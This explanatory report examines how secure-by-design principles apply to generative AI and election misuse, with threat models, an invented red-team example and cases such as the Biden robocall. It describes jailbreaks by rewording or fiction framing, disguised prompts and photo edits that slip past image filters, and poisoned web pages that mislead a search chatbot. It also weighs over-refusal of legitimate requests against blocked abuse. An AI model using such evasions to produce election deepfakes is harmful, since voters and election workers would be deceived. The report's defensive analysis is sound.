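# Secure-by-design generative AI and safeguards against election misuse

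## What does secure by design mean, and how does misuse differ from attack?

Secure by design is an approach to making software in which the maker builds security into a product from the first design decision and takes responsibility for the outcome. The US government and its partners began urging the software industry to adopt it in April 2023, and six months later they extended it to companies that make artificial intelligence. The approach developed in response to attacks, in which someone breaks into a product and harms the people who bought it. Elections also bring a risk of misuse, in which someone who wants to deceive voters opens an account with an AI company, pays the monthly fee and asks for what they need.

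### Generative AI and its weights

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines it as the branch of AI that develops models able to generate content with properties similar to those of their training data. To train such a model, a developer runs an enormous number of examples through it and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its output resembles the examples. The weights determine how the model generates its output, and anyone with a copy of them and the right hardware can run the model.

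The safeguards a developer can apply depend on who holds the model's weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users reach the model through the developer's app or through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can inspect it, refuse it, record it or close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight.

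*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary models. A user refused by a hosted service can therefore often download a slightly older alternative.

### From default passwords to AI

Manufacturers of internet-connected equipment have often shipped every unit of a product with the same password and relied on buyers to change it. Many never do, so anyone who knows the factory password can log in. Hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised critical infrastructure in the United States this way, Industrial Cyber reported in *New CISA alert urges manufacturers to eliminate default passwords, strengthen cybersecurity principles*. In the alert, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) urged manufacturers to eliminate default passwords because years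 of evidence had convinced it that thousands of customers would not fix the problem one by one. A manufacturer can fix it for all of them, for instance by giving each unit its own password or by making the device unusable until the buyer sets one.

The current use of the term "secure by design" comes from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance by CISA and its partners. It calls a product secure by design if its maker has built it to give reasonable protection against people trying to get into devices, data and connected infrastructure. Secure by default, which the guidance treats as one form of secure by design, means that the product is safe out of the box, with the most important protections already on at no extra charge. The guidance compares these protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car. Customers may still loosen the settings, but the product should make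 clear that they are taking on risk.

The first version appeared in April 2023, and New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) published a copy as *Joint Guidance Security by Design and Default*. Its central demand was that makers treat their customers' security as a core business goal and start from that goal before development begins. An expanded edition followed in October, by which time CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI were working with partners in twelve other countries and with a network of incident-response teams across the Americas.

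With the October edition, CISA also announced that its recommendations now covered manufacturers of AI systems and models. The agencies reasoned that AI might differ from traditional software and that some practices might need adapting, but that the fundamentals still applied. CISA officials Lai and Spring were blunter in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, writing that AI is simply a type of software system and that its makers had been skipping security practices other software makers already accepted. They had a point, since an attacker who can get in through an unpatched server does not need an exotic trick against the model. But they put off discussing how adversaries might use or misuse AI systems to "a future blog post".

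CISA had to rely on persuasion for most of this. Its *Secure by Design* page lists more than 200 software manufacturers that have signed a voluntary pledge. The campaign has since weakened somewhat within government. Its former chiefs, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have started their own software safety organization (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). In October 2026, the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*).

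### Attack and misuse

In an attack, an outsider harms an AI system or the customers who rely on it. In misuse, a hostile customer harms the public with a system that is working as designed.

Secure by design, as CISA and its partners describe it, is about attacks. In a footnote, they limit the word "safety" to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. A voter who sees a fabricated photograph on social media is not a customer of the company whose software produced it, and no cyber activity in the usual sense has taken place.

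AI developers have had to define misuse themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The paper recommends securing the model's weights against thieves, and dealing with hostile users by limiting what the model will do for people and monitoring how they use it. It addresses harm on a scale that would damage humanity, far beyond that of a fake campaign photograph, but the same division of remedies applies to smaller harms.

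Three cases show where the line falls, and that it is not always clean.

Suppose first that thieves copy the weights of a hosted model. This is an attack, and NIST classes it as a compromise of privacy, a category that covers the developer's secrets as well as users' data. Secure by design applies here in its original form, which means the developer should harden the servers and let very few people access the weights on their own authority. The theft may also harm others, because safeguards that depend on hosting, such as the developer's filters and account checks, no longer apply once the thieves run the model on their own machines. They can then use it against voters or anyone else.

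Suppose someone fills a few hundred web pages with the wrong date for an election, and a chatbot that searches the web repeats that date to a voter who asked in good faith. This is voter demobilization, which means discouraging people from voting or tricking them out of it. It is also an attack, even though nobody has broken into anything. The user did nothing wrong, and the system failed at its job. It fits what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which an attacker exploits users' trust by making a system produce output that serves the attacker's ends. CISA's definition fits less well because it refers to gaining access to devices and data, and anyone can publish a web page. But CISA's requirement that makers take responsibility for how their products affect customers applies directly, since the voter is the customer.

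The third case is a paying subscriber who asks an image generator for a photograph of an election worker tipping ballots into a bin, then posts it as real. The image is a deepfake, a realistic generated or altered image, audio clip or video of something that did not happen. It harms the election worker and the voters, but there is no flaw to patch. The subscriber logged in with a valid password, no data leaked, and the generator produced an image on request, which is the service its maker sells.

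The comparison with default passwords starts to fail here. A manufacturer can abolish default passwords without taking away anything an honest customer would miss, but a developer that blocks the ballot photograph also blocks the director of a political thriller and the county official who wants a picture for staff training. Their requests may be worded exactly like a malicious user's. The harm comes from what the subscriber does with the picture afterwards, which the developer may never see.

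The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines, asks developers to manage the additional risk that a model brings, because harm usually takes a chain of steps, of which a model helps with only some, and hostile actors may already have tools that suit them better. That seems the right measure of a developer's responsibility. The deceiver is the wrongdoer, people faked photographs long before generative AI, and a picture does no harm until someone spreads it and others believe it. But the developer still has a real responsibility, because a tool that lets people with no skill make convincing fakes in seconds changes who can deceive and how often. The developer is also the one who can make a single change that applies to every user, which was CISA's argument about passwords.

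Evidence on actual abuse supports this. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They use "misuse" more broadly than this report does, to include attacks on AI systems, but they count those attacks separately. In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited what the tools could already do, mostly with little technical skill. Almost all the attacks on AI systems were research demonstrations, and the team found only two real-world attacks. The most common goal, at 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion. The cases are now more than two years old, and press reports are a skewed sample because covert operations try to avoid coverage and many successful attacks go unpublicized. Still, that bias can't easily explain such a wide gap between the number of cases that exploited the tools' existing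 capabilities and the number that attacked the systems.

Safeguards against misuse can themselves be attacked. If the image generator refuses to make the ballot photograph, the subscriber may reword the request or present it as fiction until the generator complies. This is called a jailbreak, and it is an attack whose purpose is misuse. NIST puts such attacks in a separate category, "misuse enablement", because the attacker wants to get around the system's restrictions, not to damage the system or steal from its owner.

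Whether an incident is misuse or an attack also depends on whose product is being considered. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, reports that in February 2026 a person with little skill used several commercial generative AI services to mount a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The incident was customer misuse of the AI companies' services, but for the device makers it was an attack of the kind that secure defaults are meant to stop.

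### Who the hostile actors are

A hostile actor is a state, group or person that tries to do harm by using or attacking an AI system. Developers plan for these actors with a threat model, a written account of who might do harm with or to a system, how, and with what effect. In elections, four kinds of actor matter most, and they differ in money, patience and fear of exposure.

A foreign state has the staff and time to run an influence operation for years. Such an operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway opinion or an election, often through fake people or outlets. If one AI company closes the state's accounts, the state can open more or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Its weak point is that it badly wants to stay hidden.

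The domestic operative works for a party, campaign or cause in their own country and wants to win a particular contest. This actor is the hardest to define, because most of what campaign staff do with AI is ordinary politics. Marchal and colleagues found that both party staffers and state-sponsored actors were behind emotive synthetic images of urban decay, and they warn that some political uses deceive people without breaking any AI company's rules.

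Either of them can hire a firm to do such work. The firm brings experience and the right software. It also separates the account holder from the beneficiary, so a developer that traces a suspicious account may find a marketing agency and never learn who the client was.

A lone prankster has no budget and perhaps no plan beyond getting a laugh or some attention. A single obstacle may make this person give up, but without one, the prankster's fake can spread as far as a government's.

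The developer rarely knows which of the four is making a request, and a request from any of them looks much like one from a satirist or a civics teacher.

### Feasible at release

A safeguard is any measure by a developer that prevents, limits, detects or exposes misuse. The simplest is a usage policy, the published rules on what people may use a system for, which does little unless it is enforced. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal, or over-refusal when the request is legitimate. They can run a classifier, a program that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as permitted and suspicious. They can also help people recognize generated material later by attaching provenance, information on where a piece of media came from and how it was made or changed, or by adding a watermark, a visible or hidden signal in the content that marks it as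 generated.

The test for each of these is whether it is feasible at release, meaning that a developer can build and test it before launch and then keep it on without blocking much legitimate use. The requirement to build and test before launch comes from secure by design. CISA and its partners wanted to break the cycle in which makers ship products first and fix them later. Late fixes help especially little in an election, because the vote isn't rerun after a filter improves. Work that continues after launch can still qualify. A system for spotting hostile accounts has to watch real users to be useful, but a developer can have it running on the first day.

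The second half has no counterpart in the password case, and it rules out some measures that would otherwise look attractive. Shah and colleagues consider removing a dangerous capability from a model entirely. They report that the technique remains elusive and might damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Removing a model's knowledge of voting would be worse still, because it would stop the model from telling people where their polling place is as well as from misleading them about it. How much lost use counts as "much" is a judgement with no agreed figure, and it has to rest on measured rates of over-refusal as well as on how much abuse a safeguard stops.

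CISA and its partners accept that products built their way will still have vulnerabilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute is more candid about misuse. It says that safeguards are often brittle, that methods for evaluating them are new, and that a developer who follows every practice in its guidelines still has no guarantee of preventing misuse. The scenarios in its draft involve weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, with no election scenario to test against.

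The standard is stricter for open-weight models because developers lose control of a model once they release it. Companies that host their models rely on a mixture of training, classifiers and policy enforcement. None of these gives reliable assurance once people can modify the model and share it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

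## What must a developer do to put security first?

CISA and its partners based their guidance on three principles, which they apply to every AI system: a maker should take responsibility for its customers' security outcomes, practise "radical transparency", and have its top executives lead the effort. British and American agencies later published a longer list of duties for AI developers. Both documents are advisory, so their effect depends largely on how companies apply them as launch dates approach.

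### What the three principles change inside a company

A developer that takes responsibility for its customers' security judges itself by how well they withstand attacks rather than by how much it spends on security. Many developers ship products with risky settings and a "hardening guide", a manual that customers must find, understand and apply at their own expense. CISA and its partners want developers to ship safe settings instead, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of changing each one. They also want developers to remove the cause of a flaw throughout a product, because patching only the reported instance often leaves the same mistake elsewhere in the code, where attackers find it.

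A developer that puts security first spends some of its budget on work customers will never notice, such as rewriting old code in a language that prevents a common kind of memory error. It also gives up income, because the agencies object to charging extra for security logs or a second login check. The agencies accept that development may cost more and that small developers may struggle, though they expect savings on patches later. Easterly, CISA's former director, wrote in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* that making software safer "isn't easy or cheap". She compared it to the work on car safety in the 1960s, when seatbelts and crumple zones saved far more lives than responding to accidents did.

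Radical transparency means publishing information that companies usually keep private. The agencies' list includes high-level threat models, a roadmap for improvement, complete records of each flaw with its root cause, and a policy that lets outside researchers test products without risking a lawsuit. The agencies argue that customers and other makers gain more from this openness than attackers, who already succeed without it. They also warn against treating a high count of published flaws as a sign of failure, since a company that starts looking harder will probably find more.

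Under the third principle, a company should publicly name a senior executive responsible for secure by design, report to its board on the security of its products, and make customer security count towards promotions and bonuses. The agencies distrust the phrase "executive buy-in" because it implies that technical staff had to sell the idea to their bosses. Lauren Zabierek, one of the campaign's former chiefs, made the same point in The CyberWire's podcast episode *Secure by Design, Secure by Default, Secure by Demand* (2025), describing security as a business decision that business leaders have to make.

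The agencies urge makers to "only permit the shipping of products secure by design and default". Taken literally, this would stop many launches, but the agencies also let makers improve existing products over several versions. They never say who can stop a release. The executive they want makers to name must be able to influence investment in products, but need not be able to veto a release.

A company has to fill that gap itself. It can give the executive written authority to hold a launch and agree, before anyone sees the test results, on which results would trigger a hold. It can also require the chief executive to overrule a hold only in writing. Otherwise, the people who found the problem will have to argue for a delay after colleagues have already booked the advertising.

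### The 2023 guidelines, stage by stage

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, together with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to them, so large developers would find it hard to argue that the duties are unrealistic.

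The agencies write mainly for companies that offer AI systems using hosted models. They recognize that a company building a chatbot on another firm's model often can't see enough of that model to judge its risks. They therefore place responsibility on the supplier of each component, which should fix the risks it can and warn the companies and users further down the supply chain about the rest.

At the design stage, a developer's central duty is threat modelling. The team works out how each hostile actor could cause harm, ranks these threats by likelihood and severity, and either chooses a safeguard for each or records why it accepts the risk. NCSC and CISA want the team to consider harm to users, organizations and wider society, and to include threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data a model learns from. The team should revisit the threat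 model as attackers' methods change.

The developer then designs the system around the threat model. Under the principle of least privilege, each user and each part of the system gets only the access it needs, so a model that drafts emails cannot send them unless its job requires it. The developer should make the safest settings the default, require users to opt in to riskier capabilities, and tell them which uses it prohibits.

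During development, the main concern is components from outside suppliers, since AI companies rarely build everything themselves. An outside model file can contain hidden code that runs when someone opens it. The agencies tell developers to check their suppliers' security, scan imported models and open them in isolation, and have an alternative ready if a critical supplier falls short. Developers should also document their training data, models, standing instructions and known ways of failing, and protect their logs because these contain whatever users typed.

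At deployment, a developer should restrict access to its models and data, protect the weights from theft, and prepare an incident plan that covers different scenarios, with trained responders and offline backups. It should release a system only after evaluating its security with methods that include benchmarking and red teaming.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that gives a comparable score. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and look for failures that nobody anticipated. A useful exercise starts from the threat model. Each tester gets a goal and the same access a real adversary would have, and records every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. The developer fixes what it can, and the testers try again with new approaches, since a fix may block only the exact wording that exposed the problem.

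However, the guidelines don't set a minimum evaluation result that a system must achieve before release. They require "appropriate and effective" evaluation and honesty with users about known limitations, so a developer could find a serious weakness, disclose it and launch anyway without clearly breaking them.

In the last stage, operation, developers should watch for sudden and gradual changes in a system's behaviour, and log users' inputs, within the limits of privacy law, so that they can investigate later. They should also deliver updates automatically, but test major ones as they would a new version. Such testing matters more for AI than for most software because a small change to a model's data or instructions can alter how it responds to unrelated requests. After an update, a model may therefore answer requests it used to refuse.

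### What has followed since 2023

The British government built on these guidelines in a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, which added a fifth stage for retiring a system safely. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on that code a few months later. In July 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency, with partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands, issued guidance on programmes that let outsiders report flaws, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. SAFECode, an industry nonprofit that promotes secure software development, has also revised its advice and announced new material on AI in *Updated guidance expands AI considerations and strengthens assessment resources*.

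These documents are mostly about attacks. For misuse, the closest official counterpart is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft of 2025.

CISA's own programme survives, but with much less support. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported that the departure of Zabierek and Lord left its future uncertain. Bridget Bean, then acting director, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". Some people who followed the programme were pessimistic.

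Politics seems to have played a part in the cuts to CISA and its diminished role. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an anonymous source saying that President Trump associates CISA with its former director's claim that the 2020 election was extremely secure. If that's right, the agency that asked AI companies to put security first lost influence partly because of its work on elections.

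In August 2026, CISA published a review of software flaws from the previous two fiscal years, summarized in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026). Of the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue, 41.5% belong to types that have appeared on a standard list of the top 25 weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames company culture and slow adoption of secure by design. That's a discouraging record for a voluntary approach, especially since these are familiar mistakes with known remedies.

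Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that the software industry rewards speed to market over customer safety, and that AI tools are now exposing defects that have been in products for years.

### Does secure by design cover misuse?

The 2023 guidelines give mixed support for treating election misuse as a security problem. Their goal is systems that work as intended and keep data from unauthorized people. But they exclude safety and fairness tests, and a test of whether an image generator will make fake ballot photographs would normally count as a safety test. Even the duty to consider wider society applies only when part of a system "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", which is not the case when a generator produces a convincing fake on request.

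NCSC and CISA also tell developers to "prevent the use or deployment of your system in malicious ways". They want developers to keep logs that support investigations of misuse as well as break-ins, and to place protective limits on a model's output where necessary. They give no tests or examples for these duties, so a developer could satisfy them with a paragraph in its usage policy.

CISA's leadership soon applied the idea to elections. In January 2024, Easterly published an article in *Foreign Affairs* with Scott Schwab, the chief election official of Kansas, and Cait Conley, CISA's senior adviser on election security (Sivesind, 2024). They argue that generative AI would intensify existing risks to the 2024 election without creating fundamentally new ones. Their examples include someone impersonating an election official to give out false polling hours, and deepfakes of election workers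 counting fake ballots.

Easterly, Schwab and Conley ask AI companies to develop tools that identify generated content, and to design and deploy their systems with security as the top priority so that hostile actors cannot misuse them. The second request treats protection against misuse as part of security, but they don't specify what a company should build or how to tell whether it has succeeded. Most of the article's advice is for election officials, who should turn on second login checks, agree on passphrases to defeat cloned voices, and build trust with local media well before election day.

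The case for this wider reading starts from the original campaign's argument that one change by the maker reaches every user. Safeguards are also easier to build in before launch, when nobody depends on a feature and the company can still drop it. Developers already work partly this way. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes protections at several levels, backed by human investigators. The companies use these because a written policy does little to stop a determined person.

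One objection to the secure-by-design principles is that they assume a customer who wants protection. CISA and its partners hope that buyers will demand secure products, but a hostile user would pay for fewer safeguards, and the voters who need those safeguards aren't the customers. Secure defaults have the same problem, because a propagandist who turns off an election filter puts other people at risk, unlike a customer who turns off a seatbelt alarm at their own risk.

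Transparency also becomes harder. A developer can patch a software flaw and then publish the details, but it may have no fix for the requests its election filter misses. If it publishes exactly which requests those are, hostile users can start using the list immediately.

Any developer's control is also limited. The Center for Democracy and Technology's brief *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024) calls for an "ecosystem approach" because deceptive material reaches voters through social networks, private messages, robocalls, television and radio. It still considers developers' policies necessary. But a company that promised to take responsibility for the outcome of an election couldn't keep that promise, and would have a reason to block a lot of ordinary political speech.

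On balance, developers should use secure-by-design methods against misuse but claim less for them, because none will work as cleanly as abolishing default passwords. Threat models, safe defaults, tests before release and an executive who can say no all help against a hostile customer. Developers must also take responsibility for everyone the product could harm, not only customers, and keep control of the riskiest settings. They should publish their rules, test methods and overall results, but share the details of working evasions only with people who can help fix them.

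### A worked example: an image generator before a national vote

Suppose a company of eighty people plans to launch an image generator eight weeks before a national election. The generator is a hosted model that makes realistic photographs from written descriptions and edits photographs that users upload. The company has put its head of product in charge of making the generator secure by design and given her written authority to hold the launch. The details and figures are invented.

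In the design stage, ten months before the vote, her team spends two days on a short threat model with a retired election official.

| Who | What they might do | Possible harm | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Make hundreds of photographs of "ballot fraud" from many accounts | Voters doubt the result | Block realistic scenes of ballot tampering; limit volume |
| Campaign operative or hired firm | Put a candidate in an invented scandal two days before the vote | The candidate has no time to respond | Block realistic images of candidates |
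| Prankster | Make a notice that a polling station has closed | Some people don't vote | Check finished images for false voting notices |
| Account thief | Take over a film studio's account that has looser settings | Any of the above, under a trusted name | Require a second login check |

The last row is an attack that leads to misuse, so an ordinary security measure protects voters as well as the studio.

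The team decides to allow cartoons of candidates, which satirists need and few people will mistake for photographs. Film studios and election offices can apply for looser settings, but staff must approve each application. For campaigns, the invented company adopts a rule similar to the one in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. OpenAI bans the use of its products for mass campaign messaging, including images and video, but lets campaigns use them for work such as planning and translation.

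It also sets its launch limits now, before anyone has test results to defend. No more than 5% of the red team's attempts may succeed by any route, and the generator may refuse no more than 8% of legitimate requests. These figures are judgement calls, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

During development, the company buys a classifier from a supplier to screen requests. It opens the classifier's file in isolation, then tests the classifier on local politics. The classifier performs badly, recognizing American presidents but not the leaders of two of the country's main parties, so the company retrains it with local names and languages. An engineer also notices that the list of candidates is written into the program's code, so every change would need a new release. Because nominations close after the launch date, the team moves the list to a file that staff can update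 in minutes.

Deployment begins with red-team testing four weeks before launch. Ten testers make 300 plain requests for prohibited images, and none succeeds. Of their 200 disguised requests, 46 (23%) succeed. One disguised request asks for a tired clerk emptying a box of folded papers into a bin behind a school, without mentioning an election. The safeguards fail most often on photo editing, where 61 of 100 attempts succeed, because the uploaded picture already contains the candidate's face and the instruction can seem harmless, such as replacing a coffee cup with a bundle of cash. A separate group of teachers, journalists, cartoonists and officials sends 400 legitimate requests, and the generator refuses 22 (5.5%).

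The company adds a second classifier that examines each finished image instead of the prompt. The testers then try 200 new disguised requests, and six (3%) succeed. Refusals of legitimate requests rise to 30 in 400 (7.5%), just within the limit. Safeguards on photo editing improve, but 35 of 100 attempts still get through.

The head of product can launch everything, delay everything until after the vote, or launch without photo editing. The sales director wants to launch everything, and points out that rival tools already edit photographs. That's a fair argument about how much risk the company would add, but photo editing has a 35% failure rate and the limit is 5%. A full delay would deprive honest users of a generator that has met its limits, and hostile users could use other tools. The head of product launches on time and keeps editing switched off until the election result is final, so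 people with harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture, have to wait.

She should also be careful about how she reads the zero successes among the plain requests. When testers make *n* attempts and none succeeds, a common rule of thumb is that the highest plausible success rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 attempts that is 1%, so if users send 20,000 such requests before the vote, as many as 200 could succeed. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the testers', and it could be too low because someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and tell others.

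Before launch, the company rehearses its incident plan using a scenario in which a fake photograph spreads the night before the vote and a journalist asks whether the generator made it. During the rehearsal, the only engineer who can search the records is on a flight, and nobody has a phone number for the election authority. The company then trains two more people to search the records and gets the number.

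Once the generator is running, the company logs requests and keeps them for a limited time. Three weeks before the vote, engineers finish an update that makes lettering in images much sharper. Restaurants want it for their menus, but it would also make false polling notices more convincing. The company treats the update as a new version, which means repeating the full red-team exercise. There isn't time for that, so the company holds the update back from everyone, including the restaurants. It releases a repair to the login system the same day, because delaying it would leave accounts open to theft.

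## How do hostile actors use generative AI against elections?

Hostile actors have four main aims in an election: changing what voters believe about candidates and issues, stopping people from voting, making the public distrust the count, and disrupting election offices or getting into their computers. One operation may pursue several of these. Developers need to identify these aims in their threat models before they can choose safeguards. Generative AI helps with all four, though more with some than others, and nobody has yet shown convincingly that it decided a national election.

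### CISA's early forecast

CISA (2024) grouped many of these abuses by type in *Risk in Focus*, its January 18 fact sheet for election officials. Like Easterly, Schwab and Conley that month, the agency expected generative AI to make existing risks worse because hostile actors could use familiar tactics faster, more skilfully and for much less money.

The agency grouped its examples by target (election processes, offices, officials, and vendors), which suits its job of protecting election infrastructure. Developers also have to plan for abuses that this grouping leaves out, such as a faked scandal about a candidate, which damages no office or machine. Sorting abuses by aim covers both attacks on election infrastructure and attacks on candidates.

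### What AI makes cheaper, and what stays hard

Generative AI greatly helps attempts to change voters' beliefs because it makes content cheap to produce. A foreign operation used to need writers fluent in the target country's language. By 2024, the Russian operation Doppelganger was using AI to post comments in five European languages and turn news articles into Facebook posts, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. AI also supplies portraits for fake accounts and videos of news anchors reading invented stories. A newer possibility is for chatbots to hold long private conversations with voters and respond to each person's doubts. No campaign could afford to hire enough people to do that for millions of voters. However, AI doesn't supply an audience or a reason for that audience to trust a stranger.

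Keeping people from voting takes less persuasion than changing their votes, because someone given the wrong polling hours can miss the election without changing their opinion. AI can imitate a familiar voice or produce an official-looking notice, and adapt either to each county and language. Hostile actors can also plant false voting information where chatbots will find and repeat it. But they still have to reach the right voters shortly before the vote, and officials can often correct the lie if they hear about it in time.

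People who want the public to distrust the vote count can use AI to make false election records, or a video in which a voting-machine vendor appears to admit to a security problem. They can also make fakes without AI. CISA's *Election Threat Updates* records that in October 2024, US agencies attributed to Russia a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. Local officials had already debunked it by then. Making a video like that takes little more than printed paper and a phone. AI would let the same people produce a version for every contested county while votes were still being counted, but it wouldn't make the losing side more likely to believe the videos.

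Most abuse aimed at election offices is attack in the sense used earlier, carried out with tools that AI companies sell. Criminals can write better phishing emails, clone a colleague's voice to ask for a password, or swamp an office's phone lines with calls from fake voters. E-ISAC's *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024), an assessment by the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre and its partners, predicted with high confidence that attackers would concentrate on election offices before, during and after that year's vote. The defences have hardly changed. CISA recommended second login checks and confirming sensitive requests through another channel, which works just as well against a perfectly cloned voice.

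### What has changed since January 2024

Conley, the CISA adviser, told a Semafor event in 2024 that generative AI would lower the barrier to entry and so bring in more hostile actors. That prediction now looks right, and election offices have to expect unskilled attackers like the one in GAO's February 2026 incident as well as foreign intelligence services.

State propagandists also use AI for more than writing posts. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

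Meanwhile, election officials have less help because CISA has lost many of its staff since it helped expose the Pennsylvania video. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting where the policy analyst Isabel Linzer said there was a sizeable communication gap between AI companies and election officials. Survey data presented there showed that one of officials' main worries was that generated content would undermine public trust in elections.

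### The New Hampshire robocall

Three days after the date on CISA's fact sheet, and two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of people in the state received a call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC, the US communications regulator, fined the man responsible and reconstructed how he did it.

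On Friday, January 19, a political consultant named Steve Kramer asked a robocall company to place about 25,000 calls that Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who was skilled with AI tools. The script included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. The magician, whom Kramer's father paid $150, used ElevenLabs voice software and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13.

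The rest of the plan needed no AI. Kramer gave the robocall company a list of likely Democratic voters. He wanted a New Hampshire number to appear on their phones because people would be more likely to pick up, and he found one in federal campaign filings. It belonged to the treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name, the opposite of what the call asked. Kramer wanted the calls to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, and by 7:12 the company had placed 9,581.

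The recording also gave the treasurer's number for anyone who wanted to be taken off the list. The first confused recipient called the treasurer at about 6:17. After ten more calls, the treasurer left dinner to start correcting the message. The treasurer reported it to the state's attorney general the next morning, and news organizations covered the calls that day, the day before the vote.

Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace the calls, but investigators traced them through the phone companies. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. He said he had wanted to bring about new rules, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws.

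The FCC fined Kramer $6 million: $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, doubled for the gravity of the offence. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had put many of the calls on the network, paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he had admitted orchestrating the message, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

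Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. The FCC did not need to know, because the law on false caller ID depends on the caller's intent, not the call's effect. A good impressionist could have recorded the same script, so AI mainly meant that Kramer didn't have to find one.

### The Russian and Iranian false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, described two influence operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. The Russian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, tried to turn Latin Americans against Ukraine and meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. The Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, dealt mostly with the war between the United States and Iran. Neither was mainly about an election, but an operation aimed at voters could use the same methods.

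The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

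*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two fake recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. The operators released the other during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to issue a denial.

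Other parts of the operation relied on people. The operators used the name Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, supposedly a think tank on relations between India and Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they hired and paid local researchers and published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The researchers apparently did not know who employed them.

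In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school held such an event. This led to a Polish news report, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who support Bandera from entering the country.

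The Iranian operators depended more on AI for what they published. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew little reaction, as did the comments the operators generated in batches for social media.

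Some of these placements were less impressive than they sound. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without staff review. More worryingly, the London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News reporting that NPR cites.

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, and few get above 2. Johnson writes that it gave Dark Clark a 5 and Bogus Bylines a 4, the first time it had reported operations it considered high-impact. But the scale measures how far a story spreads into public discussion, so a 5 doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. OpenAI can read what operators typed into ChatGPT, but it has to piece together the rest from public traces and from reports written to impress a superior.

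### How well AI persuades people in experiments

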